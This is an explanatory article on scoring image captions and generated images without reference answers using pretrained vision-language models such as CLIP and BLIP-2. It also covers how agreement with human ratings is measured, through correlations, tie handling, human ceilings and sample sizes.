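# Scoring images and captions without reference answers, using pretrained vision-language models

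## What it means to score an output without a reference

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images together with text. Such a model can caption a picture or answer a question about it, and researchers can also use the pretrained model to score how well a text fits an image. They use this score to evaluate captioning systems, which describe a given image, and text-to-image systems, which make an image from a written prompt. The score is reference-free if it depends only on the system's output and the input the system received. The older practice is to compare the output with references, which are correct answers made by people, such as captions by people who looked at the photograph.

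### Two correct captions with no word in common

COCO, a large collection of photographs with human captions, includes these two descriptions of one picture: "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) chose this pair in *SPICE* because the sentences mean almost the same thing but share no words.

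Suppose a captioning system writes the first sentence and the only reference is the second. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) defined a now-standard metric that reduces words to their stems, lists every run of one to four words in a caption, and gives more weight to runs that appear in the captions of few images. The score is the average cosine similarity between the candidate's weights and those of each reference. The two sentences here have no run in common, so a correct caption scores zero, the lowest score possible. Captions of different scenes can also share many words. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share a run of five.

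SPICE, the metric that Anderson and colleagues proposed instead, parses captions into objects, attributes and relations, and treats each as a proposition (there is a pan, the pan is on the stove). Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's propositions found in the references and the share of the references' propositions found in the candidate, counting synonyms as matches. Across the entries to COCO's 2015 captioning contest, SPICE correlated at 0.88 with how often people rated a system's captions at least as good as a human's, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr. That figure rests on sixteen data points, though, and the advantage almost disappears for single captions. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) lists rank correlations with expert ratings of 0.449 for SPICE and 0.439 for CIDEr.

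Neither metric uses the image, so a true detail that none of the reference writers mentioned lowers the SPICE score just as an invented one would. More references help, but collecting them takes a lot of work. Vedantam and colleagues found that the usual five captions per image were too few to capture how most people would describe it, and had 683 workers write fifty for each of 1,000 photographs. COCO's organisers then collected forty captions for each of 5,000 test images, or 200,000 in total, but these can't serve as references for any other image.

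References also have a particular style, and reference-based scores reward captions that match it. Sarto and colleagues scored captions on COCO with CIDEr, on the usual scale where good systems pass 100. Captions by people got 87.6, while captions by BLIP-2, a model tuned on COCO captions, got 146.0. InstructBLIP got 142.2 when told to describe the image briefly, but 2.8 when a more open prompt led it to write about 43 words instead of ten. Between those short and long captions, CLIPScore, a reference-free score built on the model CLIP (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, *CLIPScore*, 2021), barely changed, from 0.786 to 0.828. Sarto and colleagues interpret this as robustness to length. It does show that the collapse in CIDEr comes from the references. But the comparison included no human ratings of the long captions, so CLIPScore's steady score might not reflect their quality.

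Cost aside, image generation has too many correct outputs for references to cover. "The moon is over the cow" can be depicted in any style and from any angle, and a generated image may resemble none of the collected references. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) makes the same argument about open-ended generation in general, whether there is one reference or a handful. Some metrics, such as FID and LPIPS, do use reference images. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) points out that these metrics assess how good the images look but don't measure whether they match the prompt.

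### Which side varies, and which quality counts

Scoring a caption and scoring a generated image both require a function that takes an image and a text and returns a number, but the two tasks differ in which input varies. In a comparison of two captions for the same image, any bias in the scorer toward common phrasing or longer text can change which caption ranks higher. That bias largely cancels out in a comparison of two images for the same prompt, where the scorer's biases about image style distort the ranking instead. Both kinds of bias can affect averages over many different prompts and images.

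The score also has to measure something specific. Alignment here means how well an image and a text match, not whether an AI shares human values. Perceptual quality means how natural and free of visible defects an image looks, whatever the prompt asked for. For the moon-over-cow prompt, a flawless, photorealistic picture of a cow floating above the moon has high quality but poor alignment, while a child's drawing with the moon on top has low quality but good alignment. Lin and colleagues observe that leading generators make photorealistic images that don't match the prompt, so a single overall grade can hide the failure that a user cares about.

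Captions have a similar split between accuracy and good writing. Vedantam and colleagues also noticed early that the description people like best is often not the one most typical of what people write. CIDEr is designed to reward typicality. A reference-free score does not measure it, and also loses anything a reference adds beyond the visible scene. This loss is clearest in news captions, since a photograph of a dining room does not show which charity's house tour included it. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore agreed with people's choices between news captions 65% of the time, only somewhat better than chance, while the reference-based metric METEOR agreed 93% of the time. The test favoured METEOR because raters were told to pick the caption closer to the reference. Still, Hessel and colleagues advise against reference-free scoring for news captions.

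### How the scorers work

The simplest scorer is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the image and text match.

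Training works on batches of N pairs. CLIP computes the cosine s_ij between every image i and every text j in the batch, N × N values in all, of which only N belong to true pairs. For image i, the probability assigned to its own text is

exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ),

where τ is a temperature that the model learns along with everything else. The loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability, averaged again with the same quantity computed the other way round, for each text over all the images. With batches of 32,768, every image competes against 32,767 wrong texts at a time. Radford and colleagues had first tried training a network to predict the caption word by word, and gave it up as too slow. Asking only which text belongs to which image was a cheaper task.

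CLIP's training task affects its scores. A model can usually pick the right caption out of thousands of unrelated ones just by recognizing which things are present. A random batch will seldom contain both "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so little in the training pushes their vectors apart. Lin and colleagues cite this pair as one that CLIP conflates. The text encoder also takes at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a caption of 120 words does not fit.

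*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues at Salesforce, 2023) connects an existing image encoder to an existing large language model and keeps the weights of both fixed. The main trained part is the Q-Former, a network of 188 million parameters between the two models. It has 32 learned query vectors, which draw information from the image encoder's output through attention layers. The Q-Former then outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, roughly a tenth of what the encoder supplied. The language model receives information about the image only through these vectors.

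Li and colleagues first train the Q-Former, with the language model still detached, on three objectives at once:

- Contrastive: as in CLIP, true pairs should score higher than mismatched ones. The Q-Former compares each of the 32 query outputs with the text vector and keeps the highest similarity. Queries and text cannot influence each other before the comparison.
- Matching: a classifier decides whether an image and a text belong together. In this mode queries and text do interact, and the wrong pairs include deliberately hard ones, which should force finer distinctions than a random batch does.
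- Captioning: the Q-Former has to produce the caption token by token, with access to the image only through the queries.

In a second stage, a linear layer converts the query outputs into the language model's input format and places them before the text, and the Q-Former learns to make the frozen language model generate the right caption. One model can therefore produce several scores for the same image and text, which may disagree: a similarity, a probability of matching, and the likelihood of the caption's words.

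InstructBLIP is BLIP-2 with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as requests. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) rewrote 26 public datasets as instructions, with ten to fifteen phrasings per task, then trained on 13 and kept the other 13 for testing. Training changes only the Q-Former; the image encoder and language model stay frozen. The Q-Former also receives the instruction, so it can extract different information from the image for a question about colour than for one about number. When Dai and colleagues withheld the instruction from the Q-Former, the average score on the training tasks' own test data fell from 94.1 to 89.8. For multiple-choice and yes/no tasks, they computed the likelihood of each permitted answer and chose the most likely one, instead of letting the model write freely. These likelihoods can also serve as graded scores.

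*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler design, LLaVA. CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of features, a single trained matrix maps each one into the space of word vectors, and the language model Vicuna processes the results as if they were words. Training adjusts only the matrix at first, using 595,000 captioned images, and then adjusts the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 instruction samples. The image encoder stays fixed throughout. GPT-4 wrote the instruction samples from human captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, without access to the images, so any plausible detail it added was treated as correct in LLaVA's training. The later LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small network. The image still comes before the question in the input, so the question cannot change how the model encodes the image, as it can with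 InstructBLIP's Q-Former.

Most later models keep LLaVA's outline of encoder, small connector and language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes an encoder that accepts images at their original resolution, whereas BLIP-2 shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and a connector that merges each two-by-two block of features into one token. Its successor, Qwen3.5, goes further in mixing visual and text data. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), it trained natively on text, image and video tokens in one interleaved stream, and Alibaba (2026) puts the amount at trillions of vision-language tokens. These models now do the scoring. *DEPICT* (2026) compares scoring methods on eleven models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families.

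### Cheap scores and inherited errors

Hessel and colleagues note that people judge a caption by looking at the picture and reading the sentence, and a reference-free score at least has the same inputs. It also takes little compute. COCO's 2015 contest required 255,000 human judgments, and CLIPScore can score that many image-caption pairs in little over an hour on one consumer graphics card. Fixed weights will give the same pair the same score next year, whereas human studies are hard to reproduce. The method also works on pictures nobody has captioned. When Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on 250 private photographs that had never been online, it picked the caption most people preferred in 86% of cases.

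Without a reference, the scorer's own mistakes can become part of the measurement. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues this for translation and summarisation. A generator scores possible outputs for a given input and searches for a high-scoring one. A reference-free metric also depends only on the input and output, so it is in effect a generator, and the output that maximises it counts as perfect by definition, however bad it is. In one of the paper's examples, a German sentence describes a man with a hangover, using a word that also means "tomcat". The translation that maximised one metric rendered the hangover as "one powerful cat" and scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6.

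Their evidence has gaps. They could not afford to have people rate the optimised outputs, so they used reference-based metrics instead. The bias against human writing was also milder in a metric trained on human ratings. But the argument applies to captions with little change, since BLIP-2 both writes captions and scores them. It applies less directly to generated images, because the scorer usually cannot generate images. A defender of reference-free scores would say that checking an image against a prompt is easier than generating the image, so a scorer can soundly judge generators more capable than itself. This defence depends heavily on whether checking is still easier when the prompt is hard. Lin and colleagues suspect that judging an image against a prompt full of objects, attributes and relations may be about as difficult as generating it.

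Adding a second scorer is of limited help because pretrained vision-language models can share components or training data. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, and CLIP was used to select captions for BLIP-2's training data. Li and colleagues generated ten captions for each web image, ranked them together with the original by CLIP similarity, and kept the top two. If CLIP scores an output wrongly, LLaVA and BLIP-2 may well do the same, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the score is right.

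Averaging over many images removes random errors, but not errors that always point the same way, such as the social biases from web data that Hessel and colleagues warn about. It also doesn't make the scores easier to interpret. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that training for retrieval teaches CLIP-like models to rank, but leaves the size of the cosine hard to interpret. A caption that scores 0.30 may well fit better than one that scores 0.25, but this doesn't establish a fixed cut-off for a good fit.

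### The choices, in order

Using such a score involves five decisions, and their order matters because each later decision has to be tested against the earlier ones.

1. Fix the human yardstick: which quality people are to rate, on what kind of outputs, and how far the raters agree among themselves, since that agreement sets the human ceiling for any scorer.
2. Choose how to get a number from the model. It can be a similarity, the likelihood of the text, the probability of an answer to a question about the image, or a rating that the model gives in words.
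3. Choose the model. On one set of human ratings, *DEPICT* raised the correlation with people from 0.658 to 0.691 by changing the procedure on a model of 4 billion parameters, and to 0.780 by also moving to a newer one with 27 billion.
4. Test the score for bias, starting with whether it depends on the image at all, and then whether it favours particular generators or treats pictures of some groups of people differently.
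5. Decide what the score may do. Ranking finished systems exposes it to whatever errors it already has, while training a generator to raise it sends the generator looking for them.

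## Measuring how well a score agrees with people

Two papers can report very different agreement with people for the same scorer because their raters answered different questions or because they used different formulas to calculate agreement. The first step in interpreting a result is therefore to establish what the raters saw and what they were asked.

### What each dataset asks

In many datasets, raters grade one output at a time. Flickr8K-Expert has about 17,000 expert ratings of captions for photographs, from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). For its companion, Flickr8K-CF, crowd workers gave yes-or-no votes on 48,000 image-caption pairs. Hessel and colleagues use the share of yes votes as the rating. With about three votes per pair, most ratings can take only four values.

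Composite has 12,000 relevance ratings, from 1 to 5, of captions for photographs from COCO and two Flickr collections. Some of the rated captions came from the reference set, so a reference-based metric will compare those captions with themselves unless the duplicates are removed. When Hessel and colleagues removed them, the correlation between the ratings and the version of CLIPScore that also uses references fell from .600 to .554.

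TIFA160 contains 800 images, generated by five models from the same 160 prompts, which people rated from 1 to 5. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports 38,400 ratings of images and videos generated from 1,600 prompts from professional designers. Three raters judged how well each output matched its description. A 5 means that it matches exactly and a 1 that it doesn't match at all. A 4 means "a few minor discrepancies" and a 3 means "several minor discrepancies", so two careful raters could easily choose different scores for the same output.

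All of these cover the match between image and text. ImagenHub also covers perceptual quality, and its raters score each of the two as 0, 0.5 or 1. RichHF-18K has separate ratings for alignment, plausibility, aesthetics and overall impression. Its raters also mark the faulty regions of the image and the words of the prompt that the image gets wrong. Researchers can use such data to check whether an alignment score is actually responding to how good the image looks.

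Annotators can compare images instead of grading them. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *TIT-Score*, considered grades too unreliable for prompts of more than 250 words, so their fifteen annotators saw two images for the same prompt and chose the more faithful one or declared a tie. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeGenBench*, also allowed ties for alignment but not for aesthetics, and collected the two kinds of judgment separately so that neither would influence the other.

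Comparisons can still measure the wrong thing. In Pascal-50S, a set of 4,000 caption pairs with 48 judgments each, raters saw a reference caption but not the photograph, and chose between two candidates, so the data favour captions close to a reference. Pick-a-Pic contains web users' choices between two generated images. Lin and colleagues went through its 500 test samples by hand, judged about half of the labels incorrect, and kept only 100 prompts. Some of those users may have picked the prettier image rather than the one that better matched the prompt.

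### Winoground, a test of matching

Winoground has no graded ratings. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, had four experts build 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One example pairs "the tree is in the shopping cart" with "the shopping cart is in the tree". The scorer gives a number s to each of the four combinations. If caption C0 belongs to image I0 and C1 to I1, the example can earn three points:

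- Text score: s(C0, I0) > s(C1, I0) and s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1), so each image gets its own caption.
- Image score: s(C0, I0) > s(C0, I1) and s(C1, I1) > s(C1, I0), so each caption gets its own image.
- Group score: all four inequalities hold.

A scorer that produced random numbers would get 25 out of 100 on the text test and the same on the image test, since each requires two correct guesses. The group score requires both correct combinations to outrank both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible orders of four numbers do this, so the chance score is 16.7. A scorer can also do worse than chance. For example, one that favours the same caption whatever the image shows will always fail the text test. This may partly explain why CLIPScore gets a group score of 7.8 in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

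People score 85.5. Thrush and colleagues measured this by showing crowd workers one image and one caption at a time and asking whether they matched. At least ten workers judged each combination, and the share who said yes served as s. Because the figure pools the answers of many workers, a single worker might do worse.

A model can fail on Winoground for reasons other than misunderstanding word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning over the image and text, and 12.5% have captions that are unusual or close to ungrammatical. Winoground also has 400 examples, so a score has a margin of error of up to five points either way.

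### The measures, on five outputs

Suppose that people rate five images 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a scorer gives them .31, .30, .27, .21 and .23. The scorer's ranking mostly matches people's ratings but reverses the last two images.

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it depends on the distances between values as well as their order, and one extreme point can dominate it. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks, with tied outputs each given the average of their ranks.

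Kendall's correlation, tau, looks at every pair of outputs. Let C be the number of pairs that the scorer and the people order the same way (concordant pairs) and D the number that they order oppositely (discordant pairs). T_h counts the pairs tied only in the human ratings, T_m those tied only in the scores, and T_hm those tied in both. For n outputs, where k is the smaller of the two numbers of distinct values:

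tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

tau-c = 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1)/k)

pairwise accuracy = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

Five outputs make ten pairs. Eight are concordant, one is discordant (the last two images), and one is tied in the human ratings (the first two). Tau-b is therefore 7/√(10 × 9), or about .74. The ratings have four distinct values and the scores have five, so k is the smaller number, 4, and tau-c is 14/18.75, or about .75.

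AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits yes-or-no labels. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen matching image-caption pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one, with ties counting half. Using it with human ratings requires deciding which ratings count as a match.

| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Pearson | .90 |
| Spearman | .87 |
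| Kendall's tau-b | .74 |
| Kendall's tau-c | .75 |
| Pairwise accuracy | .80, or .90 if differences up to .01 count as ties |
| AUROC | 1.00 if ratings of 3 and 4 count as a match; .75 if 2 does too |

The same five scores can therefore look perfect or mediocre, depending on the statistic. Even tau-b and tau-c aren't interchangeable. Hessel and colleagues report tau-c for Flickr8K-Expert and Composite but tau-b for Flickr8K-CF.

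### What to do about ties

People give many outputs the same grade, while two cosine similarities are almost never exactly equal. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studied the effects of the same problem in machine translation. In one example, the human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Metric A gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Metric B gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so its scores differ on six pairs that people tied. Tau-b is nearly the same for both metrics, at .78 for A and .77 for B. Tau-c is higher for B, at .75 compared with .58 for A. (*Ties Matter* omits the factor of 2 from tau-c, so its printed values are half these.) Pairwise accuracy, which counts a correctly predicted tie as correct, is .93 for A and .60 for B.

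The choice of agreement measure changes real rankings just as much. In the study by Deutsch and colleagues, one metric based on GPT-4 ratings gave tied scores to about 70% of the English–German pairs. It ranked first of eighteen under tau-b, fifteenth under an older version of tau that counts a metric's ties as errors, and sixth under the accuracy measure they recommend.

That measure includes a step called tie calibration, which is meant to be fair to scorers that never tie. It tries every threshold, treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than the threshold, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. In the five-image example, a threshold of .01 turns .31 and .30 into a correct tie and raises accuracy from 8/10 to 9/10. Raising the threshold to .02 also ties the two images that the scorer had reversed, but accuracy stays at 9/10 because people did see a difference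 between them. At that threshold, a formula that ignored ties would give a perfect 1.0.

Calibration has two drawbacks. The best threshold depends on the data. For one metric, it carried over well between two years of English–German translations but badly for Chinese–English, where the share of pairs that people rated as tied had risen from 23% to 41%. Tied scores also don't form a consistent ranking, since the first output can tie with the second and the second with the third while the first and third differ.

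More seriously, a wide enough threshold ties every pair, so a calibrated scorer's accuracy can't fall below the share of pairs on which people tie. On the English–German data, giving every translation the same score got .534, and the best metric got only .605. Flickr8K-CF is probably a more extreme case. Lin and colleagues report accuracies there of 78.1% for BLEU-4, an old word-overlap metric, and 77.8% for CLIPScore, although CLIPScore's tau is twice as high. Most pairs presumably tie, which leaves little room between a useless scorer and a good one. This kind of accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of a constant score for comparison.

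Correlations have a different loophole, because the correlation for an item is undefined if all its outputs receive the same score, and researchers usually leave such items out of the average. A metric can therefore raise its average correlation by giving every output the same score on difficult items. Deutsch and colleagues produced large gains this way just by rounding a metric's scores into a few buckets. Comparisons between a judge that scores from 1 to 5 and a continuous score should therefore average over the same items.

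### Ranking generators is easier than ranking images

TIT-Score measures how well an image matches a long prompt. A vision-language model describes the image in 250 to 350 words without seeing the prompt, a text model turns the prompt and the description into vectors, and the score is the cosine between them. Wang and colleagues tested it on 2,600 images, made by thirteen generators from 200 prompts. When the generators are ordered by average rank, TIT-Score's order is close to people's, with a Spearman correlation of .929 and no generator more than three places off. But for two images made from the same prompt, TIT-Score gives the higher score to the one people prefer only 66.38% of the time, even with tied pairs excluded. Its average Spearman correlation within a prompt is about .40.

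A scorer that is often wrong about individual images can still compare generators reliably when its results are averaged over many prompts, provided its errors don't all favour the same generator. Suppose that one generator really is better than another on every prompt, and the scorer gives the better image the higher score 66% of the time, with independent errors. Over 200 prompts, the better generator would be expected to score higher on 132, with a standard deviation of about seven, so the worse generator is very unlikely to win a majority.

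Newer results from Liang and colleagues show the same pattern. They tested VQAScore, the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. Its correlation with the human ranking of sixteen generators was .87. On single pairs, its AUROC was .70, and it was right in 65% of the cases where it picked a winner.

System-level correlations are also less certain than they look, because each generator counts as one data point. By the usual approximation, a correlation of .929 over thirteen generators has a 95% interval of roughly .77 to .98. Hessel and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of .59 for CLIPScore over twelve captioning systems, and had doubts about so small a sample. Its interval is about .02 to .87. Narrowing it would require more systems, since adding images per system would hardly help.

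The system-level figure is the relevant one for a leaderboard. Someone who wants to keep the best of four images, or to reward a generator for each image it makes, needs the item-level figure, even when the system-level correlation is high.

### Pooling prompts of different difficulty

Even an item-level figure can mislead if it compares images made for different prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. In *GenAI-Bench*, images by DALL-E 3 averaged 4.3 on basic prompts and 3.4 on those that involved counting, comparison or logic. A scorer based only on how hard a prompt looked would show some agreement with people in a pooled comparison, even though it couldn't choose between two images made for the same prompt.

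Pooling images from different prompts can hide a scorer's errors within each prompt. Suppose people rate two images for an easy prompt 5 and 4, and two for a hard prompt 2 and 1. The scorer gives the first two .8 and .9, and the others .3 and .4. It misorders both pairs that share a prompt. But pooling the four images makes six pairs, and the scorer orders the four cross-prompt pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 67% and tau is .33. Pooling can also make a good scorer look bad. If cosines run lower for long prompts, for instance, a scorer may order images correctly within each prompt but not across prompts.

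The remedy is to compute the measure separately for each prompt and average the results, which Deutsch and colleagues call grouping by item. They also describe grouping by system, which tests whether the scorer can tell one generator's successes from its failures. The main accuracies in *GenAI-Bench* instead pool every pair of items. The same paper introduces GenAI-Rank, with over 40,000 ratings, for comparing images made from the same prompt.

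Pooling is sometimes appropriate. If a user plans to discard every image below a fixed score, whatever its prompt, then scores have to be comparable across prompts, and the pooled figure tests this.

### Computing a human ceiling

Raters disagree, and no scorer can predict the random variation in their ratings, which limits how well it can agree with them. The human ceiling is an estimate of that limit. One way to compute it is to compare each rater's ratings with the average of the other raters' and then average the results. The ceiling is comparable to a scorer's result only if both use the same formula and grouping. For example, a ceiling for tau within prompts is a poor guide to a Pearson correlation pooled over all prompts.

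For Pearson correlations one can also work out how well an ideal scorer would do. Let r be the correlation between two individual raters. If their errors are independent and equally large, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

and a scorer that knew the true quality exactly would correlate at √R with that average. With r = .5, the limit is .71 against one rater, .87 against the average of three and .95 against the average of ten. A correlation of .6 is therefore much more impressive against single ratings than against an average of ten.

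The two methods measure different things. With r = .5, one person correlates at only about .58 with the average of two others, while an ideal scorer would correlate at .82 with that same average. So a scorer that agrees with the raters better than they agree with one another might only be more consistent than an individual, and may still be far below the ceiling. Biases that the raters share, such as a liking for vivid colours, raise the estimated ceiling without making the ratings more valid.

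*GenAI-Bench* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of .72 for its image ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement between raters and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If .72 is roughly the correlation between two raters, an ideal scorer would have a correlation of about .94 with the average of three raters. VQAScore's Pearson correlation on those images is .50, so rater noise can explain only a small part of its shortfall from a perfect correlation. But the highest achievable correlation is probably lower among images for a single prompt, since raters can agree that a hard prompt went badly without agreeing on which image is best.

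When a score is tested on pairwise choices, the baseline matters as much as the level of human agreement. On Hessel and colleagues' 250 private photographs, human agreement was 93% and CLIPScore reached 86%, which is most of the way up from the 50% expected by chance. But always picking the shorter caption would have been right 72% of the time, and from that baseline CLIPScore covers two thirds of the distance to human agreement.

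### How many ratings are enough

For independent pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of pairs. At 66% accuracy, a margin of five points requires about 350 pairs, and a margin of two points requires over 2,100. Lin and colleagues' cleaned version of Pick-a-Pic has 100 pairs, so accuracies of 84% and 80% on it are practically indistinguishable. For a Pearson correlation near .5, a margin of .10 requires about 220 outputs, and a margin of .05 requires about 860.

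Choosing between two scorers usually takes more pairs. If both are tested on the same pairs and only one of them is right on a fifth of those pairs, about 620 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 3,900.

A sensible check of how well a scorer chooses between images might therefore use 600 prompts with two images each and three raters per pair, or 1,800 judgments. Three raters are enough to estimate the ceiling, and extra money is usually better spent on new prompts than on more raters per pair, as long as raters agree reasonably well. The images should come from generators about as good as those the scorer will judge, because a mixture of excellent and terrible images makes any scorer look good.

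These calculations assume that pairs are independent, which is often untrue of published datasets. Wang and colleagues calculated that accuracy on their 12,832 pairs must exceed 50.73% to beat chance with 95% confidence. But each prompt contributes about 64 of those pairs, all from the same thirteen images. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error around 66.38% would be 0.8 points. If the score got either all or none of each prompt's pairs right, the margin would be 6.6 points. The true margin is somewhere in between, and repeatedly resampling whole prompts with replacement and recomputing the accuracy gives an estimate of it. A variant of TIT-Score that uses a large language model for the final comparison reached 66.51%, an advantage of 0.13 points, which is much smaller than either margin.

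## Scoring by similarity or by the likelihood of the text

The simplest scores reuse what a model computes in training, such as the similarity between image and text, a matching score or the likelihood of the text, so they need no question or instruction. Researchers developed these scores between 2021 and 2024 and still use them as baselines, although better methods exist.

### CLIPScore

Hessel and colleagues put the words "A photo depicts" in front of a caption, which slightly improved agreement with people, and run the caption and the image through CLIP. If c is the caption's vector and v is the image's, then

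CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The floor at zero hardly matters, since "CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" reports no negative cosines. The cosines ranged from about 0 to .4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches this range to roughly 0 to 1, although scores above 1 are possible. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their ranking. The factor suits only ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP used in the paper. Other versions may produce a different range of cosines, so a score of .75 from one version doesn't mean the same as .75 from another.

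A variant, RefCLIPScore, also uses references. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the highest cosine between the vectors of the candidate and any reference. Suppose a caption has a cosine of .30 with the image and .85 with the closest reference. Its CLIPScore is 2.5 × .30, or .75, and its RefCLIPScore is 2 × .75 × .85 / (.75 + .85), or about .80. The factor of 2.5 matters here because cosines between two texts run much higher than cosines between a text and an image, and without the factor the smaller number would dominate the mean.

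In 2021, CLIPScore agreed with people better than CIDEr and SPICE did on most tests of literal description, even though both of those metrics had references to work with:

| Test | Measure | CIDEr | SPICE | CLIPScore | RefCLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | tau-c | .439 | .449 | .512 | .530 |
| Flickr8K-CF | tau-b | .246 | .244 | .344 | .364 |
| Composite | tau-c | .377 | .403 | .538 | .554 |
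| Pascal-50S | accuracy | 79.6% | 78.7% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| FOIL, one reference | accuracy | 82.5% | 75.5% | 87.2% | 91.0% |
| FOIL, four references | accuracy | 90.6% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 92.6% |

FOIL pairs a correct COCO caption with a copy in which one noun phrase is wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". With four references, CIDEr identifies the wrong caption more often than CLIPScore does, so references are still worth using where they already exist. The Pascal-50S average doesn't show that CLIPScore did better than CIDEr on pairs of machine-written captions (70.4% against 64.8%) but worse on pairs of correct human captions (56.5% against 65.1%).

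CLIPScore's lead on Flickr8K-Expert is hard to compare across papers. Each caption has three expert ratings, which the figures above treat as separate data points. When Hessel and colleagues averaged the three ratings instead, SPICE's correlation rose from .449 to .529, a bigger change than the gap between SPICE and CLIPScore. A metric tested against averaged ratings can therefore seem to beat CLIPScore without being better.

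They also tested which metrics complement one another by repeatedly adding the metric that most improved a prediction of human ratings. CLIPScore was always selected first on Composite, and both CLIPScore and SPICE were always among the first three selected on Flickr8K-Expert. They therefore recommend reporting one metric that uses the image and one that uses only references.

Besides the news captions, on which CLIPScore did little better than chance, they found it weak on a dataset in which writers commented on a picture in the manner of a given personality, such as dramatic or sympathetic. People found these comments more engaging than plain descriptions 65% of the time, whereas CLIPScore favoured the plain description 80% of the time. For two such comments on the same picture, CLIPScore agreed with people in 57% of cases, no better than a rule based on length alone, while CIDEr and SPICE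 agreed in 53% and 51%. CLIPScore differed from the raters largely because they were judging how engaging a comment was, whereas it measures how well a comment fits the picture.

On clip-art scenes, CLIPScore clearly beat a 53% baseline but fell short of the reference-based metrics. It did better on alt text, the descriptions of Twitter images written for blind users. Its correlation with expert ratings of 2,800 descriptions was .484, compared with .25 for length alone. The best purely reference-based metric got only .15, but it had to use the text of the tweet as its reference, and that text often doesn't describe the image.

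### BLIP-2's matching score

BLIP-2's Q-Former lets its 32 image queries interact with the text when it computes a matching score, whereas CLIP encodes the image and the text separately. A linear classifier with two classes, "match" and "no match", produces a logit (a score before conversion to a probability) from each query output. Li and colleagues average these logits to get the matching score.

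Scoring with BLIP-2's Q-Former takes more computation than scoring with CLIP. To compare 1,000 images with 1,000 captions, CLIP needs 2,000 encodings and then a million vector products, each of which takes little computation. BLIP-2 can encode each image once, but it has to run the Q-Former a million times. The difference hardly matters when scoring one caption per image.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues compared the two scores on Winoground and on several sets of human judgments of generated or edited images. Each Winoground example pairs two images with two captions made of the same words. DrawBench, EditBench and COCO-T2I have yes-or-no labels for whether an image matches its text.

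| Test | Chance | CLIPScore | BLIP-2 matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, text score | 25.0 | 27.8 | 43.3 |
| Winoground, image score | 25.0 | 11.5 | 21.3 |
| Winoground, group score | 16.7 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| TIFA160, pairwise accuracy | not given | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| DrawBench, AUROC | 50.0 | 49.1 | 60.5 |
| EditBench, AUROC | 50.0 | 60.6 | 68.0 |
| COCO-T2I, AUROC | 50.0 | 63.7 | 70.7 |

BLIP-2 is ahead on every row, but its group score on Winoground is barely above chance, while people score 85.5. Its lead on TIFA160 is small, and an appendix to the same paper lists CLIPScore at 55.8 instead of 54.1, which would halve the lead. Pearson correlations with the TIFA160 ratings were also low, at .30 for CLIPScore and .36 for BLIP-2.

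CLIPScore's image score is less than half of what random numbers would get. One would expect this if CLIP gave the two captions nearly the same vector. The image closer to one caption would then usually be closer to the other too, and CLIP would fail the example.

Results by type of prompt fit this explanation, since CLIPScore does best where recognising the setting may be enough. On Winoground examples that call for only basic skills, its group score was 40.0 for scenes, 13.0 for attributes such as colour and 8.5 for spatial relations. On harder examples, it scored 7.8 for counting, 2.0 for comparisons and zero for negation. Some of these groups are small, so the exact values mean little.

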